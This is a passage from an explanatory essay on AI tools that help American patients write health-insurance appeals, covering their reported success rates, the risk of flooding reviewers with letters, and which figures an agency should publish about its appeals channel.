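AI tools can now write fluent appeals for people who would struggle to write their own. Many of these tools help American patients whose health insurers have refused to pay for care. According to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, fewer than 1% of patients with denied claims appealed in 2023, because the process was too long or too confusing.

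Vollers (2025) reported in *AI vs. AI* that several businesses and nonprofits had launched tools for fighting denials and medical bills. By November 2026, TIME magazine had published *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026). Triage Cancer's free *Triage Health Appeals Navigator* guides patients through the appeal process and writes a letter suited to their insurance and the stage of their appeal.

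These tools can supply some of what a good adviser knows. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI. Few patients would know if a California regulator had already overturned such a requirement, but an AI tool can reuse the regulator's wording in a new appeal.

It is less clear how much the letters improve people's chances. Claimable says more than 80% of its appeals succeed, and Counterforce Health, which built Triage Cancer's tool, cites 70–75%, but IntuitionLabs, which reports both figures, advises treating them as marketing claims. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that the letters help, because Medicare Advantage appeals overall succeeded about as often in 2024. A company could test its letters by randomly giving some patients an AI-drafted letter and others a standard template, then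 comparing how often their appeals succeed.

The tools could considerably widen access for people who know they can appeal but find the paperwork too difficult. They are less likely to reach people who don't know they can appeal, unless the insurer or a charity mentions the tool in the denial notice. An agency's own chatbot could draft appeals, but an independent tool would be better because the agency has an interest in the result.

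AI tools for writing appeals could give reviewers much more work. GZERO Media's *Your new insurance advocate is AI* describes a survey in which doctors and their staff spent an average of 12 hours a week dealing with insurers' demands and denials. AI can write a reply in minutes. One doctor told the New York Times that he asks for letters four times longer than necessary, to waste the insurer's time because it has wasted his. If AI doubled the number of appeals and made each one four times as long, reviewers would have eight times as much to read. Insurers would probably use AI to summarise the letters, and patients could end up waiting while AI programs reply to each other.

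The redesigned form asks for the disputed fact and the evidence, so long letters would be mostly pointless. The housing benefit claimant needs one sentence and her payslips. AI could help her write or translate that sentence, and the reviewer would still have little to read. If everyone's appeal is equally fluent, reviewers may also pay less attention to style, which would help people who write badly.

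### What the operator should publish

Outsiders cannot tell whether a channel works from its design alone. The agency should publish at least four sets of figures every few months, because each can mislead without the others:

| Figure | What outsiders can learn | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Response times, including the slowest tenth of cases | Whether the agency keeps its deadlines | It could be quick by rejecting nearly everyone |
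| Overturn rates at each stage, with the number of cases | How often reviewers change challenged decisions | A low rate could mean good decisions or deferential reviewers |
| Who uses the channel, compared with everyone who received a decision | Which groups seldom object | Some groups may have fewer wrong decisions |
| Error rate in a random sample of unchallenged decisions | How many mistakes people miss or do not report | Auditors may miss errors that the file conceals |

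If reviewers overturn few decisions and the audit also finds few errors, the system is probably working well. If the audit finds many errors despite the few reversals, either the reviewers are too deferential or the people with the strongest cases are not objecting. Figures on who uses the channel would help show which.

A legal duty to publish data may not be enough. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) explains that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, requires insurers to report data on most health plans, including those that employers provide, but the government has only partly implemented the requirement. A duty can also be too narrow. For prior authorisation, for example, insurers may publish success rates without the number of appeals.

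The agency should also publish the causes of the mistakes it finds and what it has done about them. An entry on back pay would give the date of the first report, the date engineers fixed the system, the number of old refusals that staff reopened, and the number of people the agency then paid.
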